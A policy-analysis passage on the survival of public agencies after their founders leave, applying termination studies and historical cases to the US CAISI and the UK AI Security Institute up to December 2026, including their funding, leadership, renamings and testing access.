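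James and colleagues found that ministers made their mark by closing agencies their predecessors had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed performance targets were no more likely to be closed, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on government funding were somewhat safer. If this holds for other bodies, good work will not be enough to protect an agency. Publicity, which helped the supporters of car safety and toxic waste laws, can also attract a minister who wants to be seen making changes.

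Greasley and Hanretty, in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, studied 723 bodies that work at arm's length from ministers, such as regulators, advisory committees and grant-giving councils. They compared the government's annual lists of such bodies from 1985 to 2008 and checked each disappearance against parliamentary records and the press. They counted 420 terminations in 5,713 agency-years, an average of about 7.4% a year. At that rate, 46% of agencies would survive ten years.

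Greasley and Hanretty defined termination more broadly and also included many small advisory committees, so this does not show that British agencies are twice as fragile as American ones. They counted mergers, splits and replacements as terminations because a new body has to earn its reputation again. For example, they counted the regulator of the National Lottery. Its head resigned in 1998 after a court case between two people who had competed for the lottery licence, and the new Labour government replaced the regulator with a commission. But Labour wanted stronger regulation of the lottery, so the change may have served the founders' purpose.

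Greasley and Hanretty also recorded the main public reason for creating each body: to regulate an activity, to make decisions free of political bias, to supply expertise, or to represent citizens or users. They expected governments to hesitate before closing a regulator, because closing one would make investors doubt the government's other promises. Regulators did face half the risk of being closed that representative bodies faced. Bodies created for impartiality or expertise also seemed safer than representative ones, but the evidence for this was weaker.

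Legal form mattered too. At any given time, non-ministerial departments and bodies with executive functions were a little over half as likely to be closed as those that only gave advice. Consistent with this, the number of advisory bodies fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 about a dozen years later, according to a report by the Institute for Government, a think tank, described in Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*. The institute also found that ministers often did not understand the bodies they were closing.

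The two British studies reached different findings about politics, but both can be right. James and colleagues found that agencies were at risk from later ministers, while Greasley and Hanretty found no effect from the ideological distance between the current government and the one that had created the agency. A minister may want to replace a predecessor's agency even if both belong to the same party, and a measure of ideological distance would miss this. Greasley and Hanretty also suggest that arm's-length bodies may adapt to a new government enough to avoid closure, or that each party avoids closing the other's agencies because the other could retaliate later. If agencies survive by adapting, their survival would be weak evidence that they had kept their original purpose.

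### The test that is still missing

None of these studies appears to sort agencies by who bears the burden of a policy and who benefits. Wilson's typology predicts different dangers for agencies in each of its four categories, but nobody seems to have tested this directly on a large sample. A high hazard for agencies in general neither supports nor refutes that prediction.

Greasley and Hanretty come closest to Wilson's categories, because they classify agencies by purpose. Representative bodies closed fastest in their data. These include consumer councils, whose beneficiaries are numerous and scattered, so Olson and Wilson would have expected this result. But the category also includes bodies that speak for organised interests, and the regulators in the study probably include examples of every kind of politics. Greasley and Hanretty also deliberately recorded the reasons a government could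 give in public, so they did not code client politics, which they treat as a possible hidden explanation for creating an agency.

Carpenter and Lewis write that adding each agency's interest-group support to their data would be useful, but that tracking its changes over more than 6,000 agency-years would be "highly taxing." A simpler test would classify each of the 398 agencies only once, at its founding. Two people who did not know which agencies had survived could use debates and press reports from the time to place each one in one of Wilson's cells. Researchers could then compare the hazard of termination across the cells. This would still leave out most of what Wilson was interested in, because the study covers only legal termination. An agency that had lost its funding or come to serve the industry would count as a survivor.

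### Four agencies after their founders left

Individual histories can show some of what the counts leave out. The four agencies below all served people who were mostly unorganised, and outlasted the officials who founded them.

| Agency | Founder | Opponents | Legal protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Agricultural Economics (US, 1922) | Henry C. Wallace, Secretary of Agriculture | Farm Bureau Federation, some members of Congress | Little: a later secretary could reorganise it | Closed in 1953, with its work moved elsewhere |
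| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (US, from a 1966 law) | Ralph Nader and allies in the Senate, with William Haddon as first head | Car manufacturers | Statute with duties that courts can enforce | Still sets safety standards |
| Office of Technology Assessment (US, 1972) | Representative Emilio Daddario, later its first director | Republicans in Congress | Statute, but funding voted each year | Lost its funding in 1995 |
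| Food Standards Agency (UK, 2000) | Tony Blair's government | Retailers on labelling, and ministers after 2010 | Statute, with no minister in charge | Survived but lost some tasks |

The Bureau of Agricultural Economics produced research and forecasts that any farmer or trader could use. Lewis describes how this work made it enemies. Its predictions of cotton prices annoyed members of Congress, and its survey of a Mississippi community angered Southern conservatives because it touched on race. The Farm Bureau Federation, a conservative farmers' organisation, had consistently opposed the bureau. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, his Secretary of Agriculture, Ezra Taft Benson, closed the bureau and divided its functions between two other services.

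The case supports the prediction that a research body without strong legal protection is in danger when its opponents take office. It does not support Downs's idea that age makes a bureau safe, because this one was over thirty years old. Publication can protect an agency from capture, as Wilson's account suggests, but the case shows that unwelcome findings can also give opponents a reason to close it.

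The Office of Technology Assessment is the closest of the four to an AI safety institute, since it studied technology and had no power over companies. It advised Congress on the effects of scientific and technical developments. Daddario left in 1977 and the office lasted another eighteen years, so losing its founder cannot have been enough to end it. It also survived six years of Republican control of the Senate in the 1980s. Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, for the first time in forty years, and stopped its funding the following year.

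Republican leaders said they were trimming the legislature's own budget. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans also resented the office for moving into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. The Democratic majority had overlooked this expansion. The law that created the office stayed on the books, but without money the office could not operate. Its closure supports the prediction that a hostile government will close an agency with few organised users. It also counts against the idea that a statute is enough protection, at least where the legislature must vote the money every year. The office served Congress itself, so it lost its defenders and users together when the majority changed.

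Wilson's example of entrepreneurial politics was the road safety agency. In 1981, long after Nader's campaign, the agency under the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurance companies challenged the decision in court. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons for dropping the rule. The next year the government ordered manufacturers to phase in automatic protection unless enough states required people to wear seat belts.

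Two of the defences from the previous section worked here. The courts could act because the agency had a legal duty to make reasoned decisions about safety standards. The insurers had a reason to sue because they paid for accidents, which fits Wansley's argument about creating interested defenders. Haddon also connected the agency with the insurance industry, because he had left the agency in 1969 to lead a road safety institute funded by insurers. But the public remained unorganised, and its success depended on a wealthy industry that happened to want the same thing.

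Britain created the Food Standards Agency after a decade of food scares, including salmonella in eggs and "mad cow disease". The ministry responsible for food safety had also been promoting farming, and many people had stopped trusting it. Greasley and Hanretty cite an interpretation in which the large retailers also wanted the agency, because they needed customers to believe that food was safe. In its early years the agency disappointed both ministers and campaigners by not backing the ministers' claims about organic food or the campaigners' claims about genetically modified crops.

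Labour lost office in 2010, and the press reported that the new Conservative-Liberal Democrat government was considering abolishing the Food Standards Agency. The agency survived and kept responsibility for food safety, where its credibility benefited retailers. Ministers took back labelling, on which the agency had argued against retailers' interests, and the job of checking that food was accurately described. This looks like a partial change of purpose, in which an agency keeps a task that an organised group values and loses one that the group dislikes. But the evidence does not show that retailers caused the change, and the government may simply have wanted more control over policy. After horse meat was found in ready meals a few years later, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to the 2010 reforms.

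### Why the cases cannot settle the question

A writer could easily pick four other agencies that suggest the opposite. Of the 426 agencies in Lewis's list, 251 ended and 175 survived, so there are plenty of examples for either view. A writer could find them without knowing whether agencies with scattered beneficiaries end more often than others.

The four cases also lack a comparison group. Every agency that lasts long enough loses its founders, so their departure cannot by itself explain why only some agencies close. A useful comparison would include agencies with concentrated beneficiaries, which can also close. The Apple and Pear Research Council was a British body that did research for fruit growers, who funded it through a levy. It closed in 2003, after the industry had shrunk and a review had criticised its performance, and a larger horticultural council took over its work. Wilson's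 scheme puts little emphasis on the possibility that a client might become too small to support its agency.

Well-known cases are also unusual. People remember the Office of Technology Assessment because its closure was controversial, and the airbag dispute because it reached the Supreme Court. Few remember the hundreds of committees that disappeared between editions of a government list. If agencies with scattered beneficiaries tend to close without much notice, a selection of famous cases will miss many of the closures that the theory predicts.

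Each story also has several possible explanations. The Office of Technology Assessment had few organised users, but it also faced a new majority, a drive to cut spending and resentment of its work on health care. It might have survived if any one of these had been absent, but a single history cannot show which mattered most. An analyst judging a present-day agency can more safely start from the yearly hazard for agencies with a similar legal basis and political situation. The analyst can then use the cases to decide which documents to look for next: the budget vote, the order that moves a task, or the lawsuit that prevents a change.

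## Worked example: the US institute

By December 2026 the US institute had outlasted its founders by almost two years. It was still part of NIST, still tested models and still received $10 million a year, but it had no permanent director and was on its third name. On the checklist, it has avoided termination but shows signs of neglect. The evidence on capture and on a change of purpose is incomplete.

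### A new name and a new mission

Biden, Harris and Raimondo left office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February. The institute had no statute and had now lost the order that set its first tasks, so the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, could have closed it without asking Congress.

Instead, according to NIST, Lutnick "re-established" the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* records that he told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

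The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directed the institute to research how far Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, quotes the instruction in a letter to Lutnick.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the institute's mission under its third name. The institute still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses rival countries' systems, looks for hidden malicious behaviour in them and tracks international competition. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The same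 small staff therefore has to find faults in American companies' products and help those companies abroad, which is a mild version of the conflict in the offshore oil agency.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, an AI researcher formerly at Anthropic, to lead the institute, and dismissed him four days later. Khanna writes that many people blamed the dismissal on the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, and he asked Lutnick for the official reason.

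Chris Fall, an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary, took over the same month and resigned in July. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall was only filling in, but Khanna cites reports that the White House forced him out. If the official is right, the resignation was less dramatic, but the gap in permanent leadership was longer, because the only permanent appointment in 2026 lasted four days.

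Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks. In early November Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was still doing both jobs, according to ABC News.

The institute's testing programme grew during the same period. On 5 May the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. According to Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Khanna cites reports that the institute later removed documents about its agreements from public view. Without those documents, outsiders cannot check whether a developer may delay or veto publication.

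### What the institute stopped publishing

In the executive order he signed on 2 June, Trump asked developers to submit new models voluntarily and directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the institute.

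The first known protest from Congress came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd. In a letter of 26 June to two White House officials, Budd (2026) cited reports that the institute had been told to stop publishing its findings. He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the institute keep publishing "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the institute's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

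The halt in publishing that ABC News reported in November seems to have been only partial. On 17 July the institute released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (NIST, 2026). Six days later it published joint results with the British institute. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

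By early December, NIST's list of the institute's news also included an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, and advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The institute was inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for uplift studies like those the British institute runs. Either the instruction to stop never covered Chinese models and general guidance, or the White House relaxed it within six weeks.

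Khanna complained in August that the latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the Action Plan had called for this. Results on American models are also missing. Every model named in NIST's list for 2025 and 2026 is Chinese. The public can therefore read about faults in Chinese models, but not in models from the American developers whose cooperation the institute needs.

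Khanna asked for an explanation by 1 September. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute for a November story, which ABC News carried.

### Closer to the White House

Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the institute: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites the news site The Information for this, which also reported in October that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

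Trump was also reorganising the rest of AI policy. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Force is meant to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar". The institute might now take direction from Commerce, two White House offices or Clayton.

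Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains that Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The institute's second renaming was part of this change, and NIST also relabelled its general page on AI. The new name is therefore poor evidence of how the institute is faring, unlike the 2025 name, which came with a new mission.

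In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current employees. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an institute can gain influence inside the government while telling outsiders less.

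### Support in Congress

Two bills would establish the institute in law. Four senators, two from each party, introduced one of them, S. 3952, in February 2026. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give NIST 90 days to establish a centre called CAISI, whose mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI.

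The Senate bill lists 17 functions for the centre. Some are close to its present work, such as supporting red-teaming and studying safeguards against the misuse of AI for weapons. Others are much further from it, such as listing high-priority occupations for training and examining how AI could help combat fraud. Such a statute would protect the institute's existence but could give a small staff too much to do. The functions include publishing security tools and guidelines, but none of them requires the centre to publish the results of model tests.

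Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 18 June. The House science committee approved it unanimously the same month. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

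An authorisation permits spending up to a certain amount, but Congress still has to provide the money through a separate appropriation each year. H.R. 9363 would therefore allow Congress to double the institute's budget without requiring it to.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but withdrew his amendment for $100 million and another that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the institute could hire. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger sum. At a hearing in July, Kratsios agreed that the institute would benefit from more resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He explained that the experts it needed could easily earn more in the private sector. By then he had been helping to manage the institute for about three months.

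Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Scoring the predictions

| Outcome | Evidence up to December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | Still part of NIST, with staff, a budget and current work | Not met |
| Neglect | Same $10 million for three years, no permanent director since July at the latest | Met |
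| Capture | No published assessments of named American models, and access terms that outsiders cannot see | Unclear |
| Change of purpose | New mission since 2025, but no figures on how staff divide their time | Unclear |

The institute's survival for two years is not surprising. In the example based on Lewis's estimates, an agency created by executive action had a 20% yearly risk of termination when the rival party controlled both the presidency and Congress, as Republicans did from January 2025. At that rate, it would have a 64% chance of surviving two years (0.8²). Based on the same estimates, the risk should fall to about 10% a year in January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

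The score also depends on what counts as an ending. Lewis's criteria are name, location and functions. The institute has changed its name twice and some of its functions, but it is still in NIST. If its senior officials and its testing move to the White House, a researcher using these criteria might reasonably record a termination, even without an announcement.

On neglect, the institute received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. If prices rose by 3% a year, the 2026 money bought what $9.4 million would have bought in 2024, so the institute narrowly meets the checklist's budget test. Counted from Fall's resignation, the vacancy will reach the checklist's six-month limit on 20 January 2027. If Fall was only a stand-in, the vacancy has already passed the limit.

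But the theory predicts that neglect follows a loss of public attention, and attention to AI grew in 2026. The theory could still hold if voters were angry about data centres and barely knew that the institute existed, which is probably true. But that doesn't explain the events in Washington, where the White House intervened repeatedly and members of both parties wrote letters about the institute's work. The institute was short of money and leadership while powerful people were paying close attention to it. This fits Weingast's warning about agencies that depend on presidential instructions better than it fits Downs's account of fading interest.

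The pattern of publication raises a suspicion of capture, because the results that stay private concern the companies that supply the institute with models. But no public evidence shows that those companies asked for this, and OpenAI wanted Congress to give the institute more money. Security is another plausible explanation, since a report on how well a model can attack computer networks might help an attacker. To tell which explanation is right, an analyst would need the access agreements, or an example of an embarrassing finding that the institute withheld even though it posed no security risk.

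The evidence for a change of purpose is also incomplete. The published assessments have moved towards Chinese models, and competition with China has stronger political support than the original mission did. But the new draft on uplift studies continues the kind of work the institutes began with. This is what we would expect from davekasten's reading of Wilson, in which staff carry on their old tasks under a new label. Figures on how staff spend their time would settle whether the purpose has changed.

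### Rival explanations

The change of president explains most of what happened in 2025, since a new president usually brings in new people and priorities. It explains much less of what happened in 2026, when the administration dismissed Burns four days after hiring him and restricted the institute's publications a year after giving it a new mission. These decisions look like the result of disagreements within the administration.

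Because the institute had no statute, Lutnick and the White House could rename it, rewrite its mission, share its management and limit its publications without a vote in Congress. The lack of a statute does not explain why they wanted to make these changes. A statute would not have prevented all of them, since S. 3952 would leave the institute free to keep its test results private.

Tight science budgets in general are a weaker explanation for the institute's budget. The $10 million dates from fiscal 2024, when Biden was president and the founders were still in charge, and it has not been cut since. A better test would be to compare the institute's funding with that of NIST's other laboratories over the same three years, to show whether Congress treated the institute differently.

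The institute may have survived because it gained new patrons. Lutnick re-established it, the Action Plan gave it tasks, and Obernolte and Senator Todd Young, who introduced S. 3952, tried to give it a basis in law. The theories of decline apply less well to an agency that other politicians adopt for their own reasons. The new patrons valued its ability to assess Chinese models and reassure industry, which would explain both its survival and its new mission.

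This seems the best explanation so far, but it doesn't explain why patrons who say the institute needs more resources have left it without a permanent director. A dispute over control might be the reason. The June order gave the classified work to other agencies, and officials complained of poor coordination between Commerce and the White House. An administration that has not decided who should run AI testing may find it hard to choose a director or agree on a budget. Wilson's four cells don't help much here because they classify the groups outside an agency, and this dispute is between parts of the government.

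### Does a unanimous vote fit entrepreneurial politics?

Entrepreneurial politics should produce an organised opponent, but a unanimous committee vote suggests that none had emerged, or at least that none had persuaded any member. The vote fits client or majoritarian politics better, as one would expect for an institute whose testing is voluntary and places very little burden on developers.

Unanimity does not rule out entrepreneurial politics, however. The 1966 car safety law, one of Wilson's standard examples, passed the Senate by 76 votes to none. The car manufacturers had resisted safety standards, but by the time of the vote, publicity about dangerous cars had made it risky for senators to side with them. An analyst therefore has to find out whether a bill had opponents who lost or had none at all. Nobody is known to have campaigned against H.R. 9363.

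The vote is also less remarkable because most of the other AI bills at the committee's meeting passed unanimously too, and a related bill on computing resources for researchers passed 29–0. One exception was a bill to improve how NIST measures data centres' use of energy and water, and even that caused more conflict than the proposal to make the institute permanent. One Republican opposed it, and Representative Luz Rivas, a Democrat, said the majority had threatened to withdraw it if she offered an amendment on how data centres affect nearby communities.

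The committee also avoided the questions most likely to divide it. The chairman, Brian Babin, wanted to authorise the institute in a way that would "not undermine future progress on the bill", and Obernolte withdrew both of his amendments. The vote therefore shows that members agreed on a small, voluntary institute. It is little evidence of whether they would support a budget of $100 million, and no evidence of whether they would support powers over developers.

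The record for this decision could read as follows. *Decision: to write the US institute into law as a voluntary tester, as of December 2026. Cell by stakes: majoritarian or client politics. Cell by organisation: client politics. Evidence: a unanimous committee vote in June, requests for more money from developers and safety groups, and no known campaign against the bill. Change to entrepreneurial politics if the bill gains binding powers and developers organise against it. Reconsider the majoritarian reading if the institute still publishes nothing about American models a year from now.*

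## Worked example: the UK institute, with other countries for comparison

Since July 2024, the UK's governing party has changed, its prime minister has changed twice, and the institute's parent department has been abolished. Each government kept the institute, and in October 2026 ministers promised it another £120 million. On the checklist, it has avoided termination and neglect, although its purpose has narrowed and it briefly lost access to the newest American models.

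### Who left and who stayed

| Person | Part in the early institute | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | Prime Minister | Lost office in July 2024 |
| Michelle Donelan | Secretary of State | Lost her seat in July 2024 |
| Ian Hogarth | First chair | Stayed on under the Labour government |
| Henry de Zoete | Sunak's adviser on AI | One of the institute's two directors in November 2026 |
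| Oliver Ilott | Director in its first year | Chosen in August 2026 to lead the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Left her full-time posts in September 2026 and became Vice-Chair |

The politicians left, but most of the officials and advisers stayed close to the institute. Ilott's new team sits at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung had also been the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and stepped back for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The other current director is Nate Burnikell.

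Most of the US institute's founders held posts that a new president fills, so they left at about the same time. The UK election removed only the ministers among the founders, so the British record is weak evidence about what happens to an institute that has lost all its founders.

### A new name and a new department

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's science and technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

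Much of this was a new label for existing work, since the institute had tested for weapons and cyber risks from the start. The main addition was a team studying criminal misuse. The institute also kept some of its interest in wider social effects, and later published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. Responsibility for the institute and for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported worries that the reorganisation had scattered AI policy across several departments. One consultant no longer expected to get any work done before September or October. The institute itself moved closer to the Prime Minister, though its website still placed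 it in DSIT at the end of November.

The institute has now changed its name and location, but its main function is the same, so a researcher using Lewis's criteria would still count it as a survivor.

### Money and staff

DSIT's spending plan from before the break-up would have met the checklist's test for neglect. If prices rose by 3% a year, the £60 million planned for 2027–28 would buy what £56.6 million bought in 2025–26, and the budget would have fallen in real terms for two years running.

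The October funding reversed this. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing and research, equal to half the total DSIT had planned for the four years from 2026–27. The table assumes that ministers spread it evenly over the last three of those years, which is a guess.

| Year | DSIT's plan | With the October money |
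|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | £66 million | £66 million |
| 2026–27 | £60 million | £60 million |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year | £100 million a year |

ABC News put the US institute's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. That ratio matches the old British plan of £60 million, which is about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the British budget were £100 million a year, the American one would be about one-thirteenth of it.

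The institute had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024. By 2026 it had over a hundred.

### Access and the law

The institute still has no statute, although Labour promised one in 2024 and had a large majority in the House of Commons. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain had no law on frontier AI as of November 2026. The committee, whose members come from three parties, listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including no legal power to obtain models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release.

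In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the government is considering whether to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Reporting rules would give officials more information but would not by themselves establish the institute in law.

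In September 2026 the White House showed how fragile voluntary access can be when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted to be sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a shorter justification, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already declined to submit a model once that month.

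The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration then changed its mind. The interruption lasted 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). On 12 October ministers confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models.

A British statute would only partly remove this danger, because most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. A developer might then launch late in Britain, or face a British law that conflicts with an American instruction.

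### What the institute publishes

On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on two of OpenAI's models. With their safeguards switched off, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute disclosed that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The US institute's public list includes no comparable report on a named American model.

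The report would be better evidence of independence if OpenAI had disputed it. OpenAI itself gave both models a "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and the institute's results supported that rating.

Two days earlier, the institute's directors had written to Burnham. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) records that he quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee. The directors warned, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

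The institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 30 November. Burnham had asked for the letter to be published, and it supported the international agreement he wanted. He also told the committee that people in the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, shared the concern. So the institute can publish a warning that the Prime Minister and some developers welcome, but it would be harder to publish one that both wanted to suppress.

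Developers can influence what outsiders read even when a tester publishes a report. At the same hearing, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in another evaluator's report.

### Scoring the predictions

| Outcome | Evidence from July 2024 to December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | Three prime ministers' governments have kept it, counting its founder's | Not met |
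| Neglect | New money, two directors in post, more technical staff, and 17 days without the newest American models | Not met |
| Capture | Publishes on named American models, but its access terms are mostly private | No clear sign |
| Change of purpose | Narrower mission since 2025, same central task | Partly met |

The institute's survival is unremarkable on its own. At the average yearly closure rate that Greasley and Hanretty found, 83% of British arm's-length bodies would survive the 2.4 years since the election. James and colleagues' findings on executive agencies suggested that a body this well publicised faced a higher risk of closure, yet two new prime ministers kept it.

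This case is also a weak test of the theories of decline, because Labour was friendly to the institute and public attention rose. No theory predicted decline under those conditions, so its absence only weakly supports any of them.

The DSIT plan is a partial exception. It scheduled a real-terms cut while interest in AI was growing, and ministers then added money after a series of alarming incidents in 2026. This fits Weingast's cycle, in which politicians respond to what voters notice, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the government saw a bigger risk and paid for more testing.

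The institute's purpose may change further. Besides testing models, it now drafts international standards and helps prepare for incidents involving AI agents. A record of how many staff work on each task over time would show whether testing is becoming a smaller share of the institute's work.

### Why the two institutes diverged

Neither institute has a statute, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why the British institute has money and directors and the American one does not. A better explanation has to be a difference between the two countries that came before this outcome.

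| Candidate cause | Does the United States share it? | Place in Wilson's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary system | No | Outside the four cells |
| Cross-party agreement | In Congress, yes | Left out, as Quirk objected |
| Security agencies as users | Partly | Left out, because the cells cover groups outside government |
| Larger early funding | No | Left out |
| No large domestic developer lobby | No | Included, as part of who bears the costs and who is organised |
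| Specialist pay | To a lesser degree | Outside the cells, though close to his interest in professional staff |

*The parliamentary system* gave Burnham the power to abolish a whole department in his first week. A prime minister who disliked the institute could have closed it as easily, so the system does not protect it. Labour also failed to pass the promised statute, even though no rival branch of government was blocking it. The system may have helped with money, because British ministers who praise the institute can also fund it. In Washington, Obernolte wanted a much larger budget but could not provide it alone.

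*Cross-party agreement* is easy to find in Britain. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, told MPs that Sunak, a Conservative, deserved credit for founding the institute. But agreement among legislators was not enough in the US, where the institute's bill won a unanimous committee vote. The executive seems to explain the difference, since each British prime minister wanted the institute, while American officials disagreed about who should run it.

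*Security agencies* can be allies or rivals, depending on whether they need an institute's work or do it themselves. The UK institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends Britain against cyberattacks, on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In the United States, the NSA's role in classified testing left the US institute with less to do. Records of how often security agencies ask for an institute's results would be good evidence of which they are.

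*Early funding* is one of the stronger candidates because it came first. The British institute used its much larger starting budget to hire people whose work others now rely on. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute's testing software, Inspect, has users in several other national institutes, including the American one. This is close to what Downs meant by passing the survival threshold. But a government that cares about a project tends both to fund it well and to keep it, so the money may partly be a sign of commitment.

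*Specialist pay* probably helped the UK institute use the money to hire staff. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute pays less than private companies but still recruits leading technical people. Kratsios described the same competition for staff in Washington. Pay can explain why an institute does good work, but not why a government protects it.

*The missing developer lobby* is the only candidate explanation that fits clearly in Wilson's table. Testing mostly burdens foreign firms, and publishing the results embarrasses few British companies. The exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. But nobody is known to have campaigned against the US institute either, so a strong domestic lobby cannot easily explain its flat budget. Foreign developers also have influence in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new biosecurity laboratory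 up to £200 million in credits for their models, more than three times the UK institute's planned annual budget.

The best explanation combines early funding with the personal interest of successive prime ministers. Burnham has a particular use for the institute because Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and the institute will publish proposed international standards before the group's meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Wilson's cells don't account for a prime minister who needs an agency's expertise for diplomacy. They also leave out foreign governments, although the White House caused the most serious interruption to the institute's work.

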